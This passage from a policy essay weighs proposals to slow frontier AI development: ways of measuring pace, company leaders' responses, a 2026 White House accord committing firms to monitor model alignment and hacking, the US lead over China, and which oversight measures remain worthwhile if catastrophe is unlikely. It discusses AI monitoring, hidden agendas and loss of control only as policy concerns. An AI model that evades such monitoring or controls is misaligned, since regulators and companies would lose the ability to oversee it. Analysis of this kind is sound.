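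A limit on the pace of development needs an agreed way to measure that pace. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much by method that, under a limit of 1.5 times the earlier pace, regulators could have found the company well within the law or far outside it. Evaluators inside the company could check something more concrete, such as whether people still choose and check the experiments, but a company could satisfy a rule requiring this by having a researcher approve everything.

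### What the other companies agreed to

Other company heads quickly but vaguely supported Amodei. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

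Musk's version would not address Amodei's main concern, because AI would keep speeding up research inside the companies. It would also widen the gap between the AI that insiders use and the AI everyone else has. Plan A aims to limit that gap, and 1a3orn, who dislikes most of the plan, agrees with that aim.

The companies had commercial reasons to be vague. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up development. Investors pay for growth, so a promise to slow down means little until someone outside the company can check it. For that reason, embedded evaluators are the most valuable thing the companies agreed to.

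On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promised to:

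- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that the company fixes any problems.

None of these terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor settles on a method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is fair on pace but a little harsh on the rest, since all six signatories accepted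 outside assessment. They also agreed that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later, and legislators could use the accord's text as a starting point.

### Whether a slowdown hands the lead to China

Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The worry behind this is sound when a slowdown would use up the American lead. If that lead is eight months, 1a3orn's figure, and Chinese developers keep their present speed, American companies could delay any given capability by at most eight months before China reached it first. The limit is the same whether they slow down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. Amodei's extra year or two would exceed it.

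The same limit applies between companies. If the leader is three months ahead, it can gain at most three months by slowing down unilaterally, and Kokotajlo's audience expected it to use only one of those months.

A country can get more time by lengthening its lead or by persuading its rival to slow down too. Amodei wants to do both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he favours tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, a slowdown in American progress would slow theirs too, and the American lead would last longer than the arithmetic suggests.

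The two aims conflict. Alberto reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. A government that expects the controls to tighten has little reason to slow down voluntarily. Plan A avoids this problem by letting China catch up, which Friedman thinks Washington will refuse to accept. Cooperation may have to begin with smaller steps, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed to set up during a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline doesn't require either side to give up any of its lead.

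### Using existing AI more widely

Supporters of a slowdown say people would lose less than they fear. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's *View* argues that even if development of the most advanced models stopped today, existing ones could drive years of innovation and growth, given more data centres. Companies could therefore move computing power from building new models to running the ones they have. A company that split its chips evenly between research and serving customers could serve 50 per cent more customers by reassigning half of its research chips.

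The argument is strongest if AI spreads slowly. If hospitals and factories need ten years to reorganise around the models of 2026, they lose little when the models of 2028 arrive late. In that case, though, many of them lack staff, data and permission more than computing power, so extra chips would help less than the arithmetic implies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, a slowdown would sacrifice fewer benefits, but it would also be less urgent as a way to prevent harms from widespread use.

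Krier compares a ceiling on capabilities to rent control, which leads landlords to build less. Investors fund data centres partly because they expect better models to fill them, so some would withdraw under a ceiling. The AI Futures Project replies that AI as good as the top human experts would spread fast enough without a race to superintelligence. That holds for a ceiling as high as the project's, but not for a halt at today's level. Some people sympathetic to the plan would instead cap computing power and let algorithms improve, which one of them thinks could gain 15 to 30 years. That cap would be easier to enforce because governments can see chips and switch them off, but it would also remove the extra computing power that Semafor's argument relies on.

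### If catastrophe is very unlikely

Alexander accepts that if AI produces only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. A more moderate skeptic might expect powerful AI soon but put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. On the numbers at the start of this section, a one-year delay that held back only a quarter of the medical benefit would have to remove about a fifth of that risk to be worthwhile. A ten-year delay would do more harm than good even if it removed the risk entirely.

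Several parts of the case do not need a high p(doom):

| Measure | Reason that remains |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Legislators learn how fast AI is improving from someone other than its makers |
| An inventory of advanced chips, and equipment to monitor them | Governments can slow down later if they need to, and can enforce export controls meanwhile |
| A limit on the gap between internal and public models | A few insiders do not gain a long advantage over everyone else |
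| Publishing how companies train models | Customers and rivals can look for hidden agendas, though companies will invent less |
| A short slowdown when AI begins to run research by itself | Regulators and researchers get time to learn while the pace is still manageable |

The danger of concentrated power could justify a longer delay than this table suggests, because a small group with the only superintelligent systems could do lasting harm without killing anyone. If every company could control its models, however, a government could prevent this without slowing everyone down, by requiring the leading company to share its methods or sell access to its best system. Patients would then not have to wait for new drugs. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason for a long delay mainly when officials cannot make such rules work in time.

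Mutually assured compute destruction is the hardest measure to justify for officials who think loss of control is very unlikely, because they would be guarding against it with something more likely to go wrong. In Plan A's scenario, most work depends on AI by the mid-2030s, so a government that carried out the threat could stop hospitals, payrolls and power grids in both countries.
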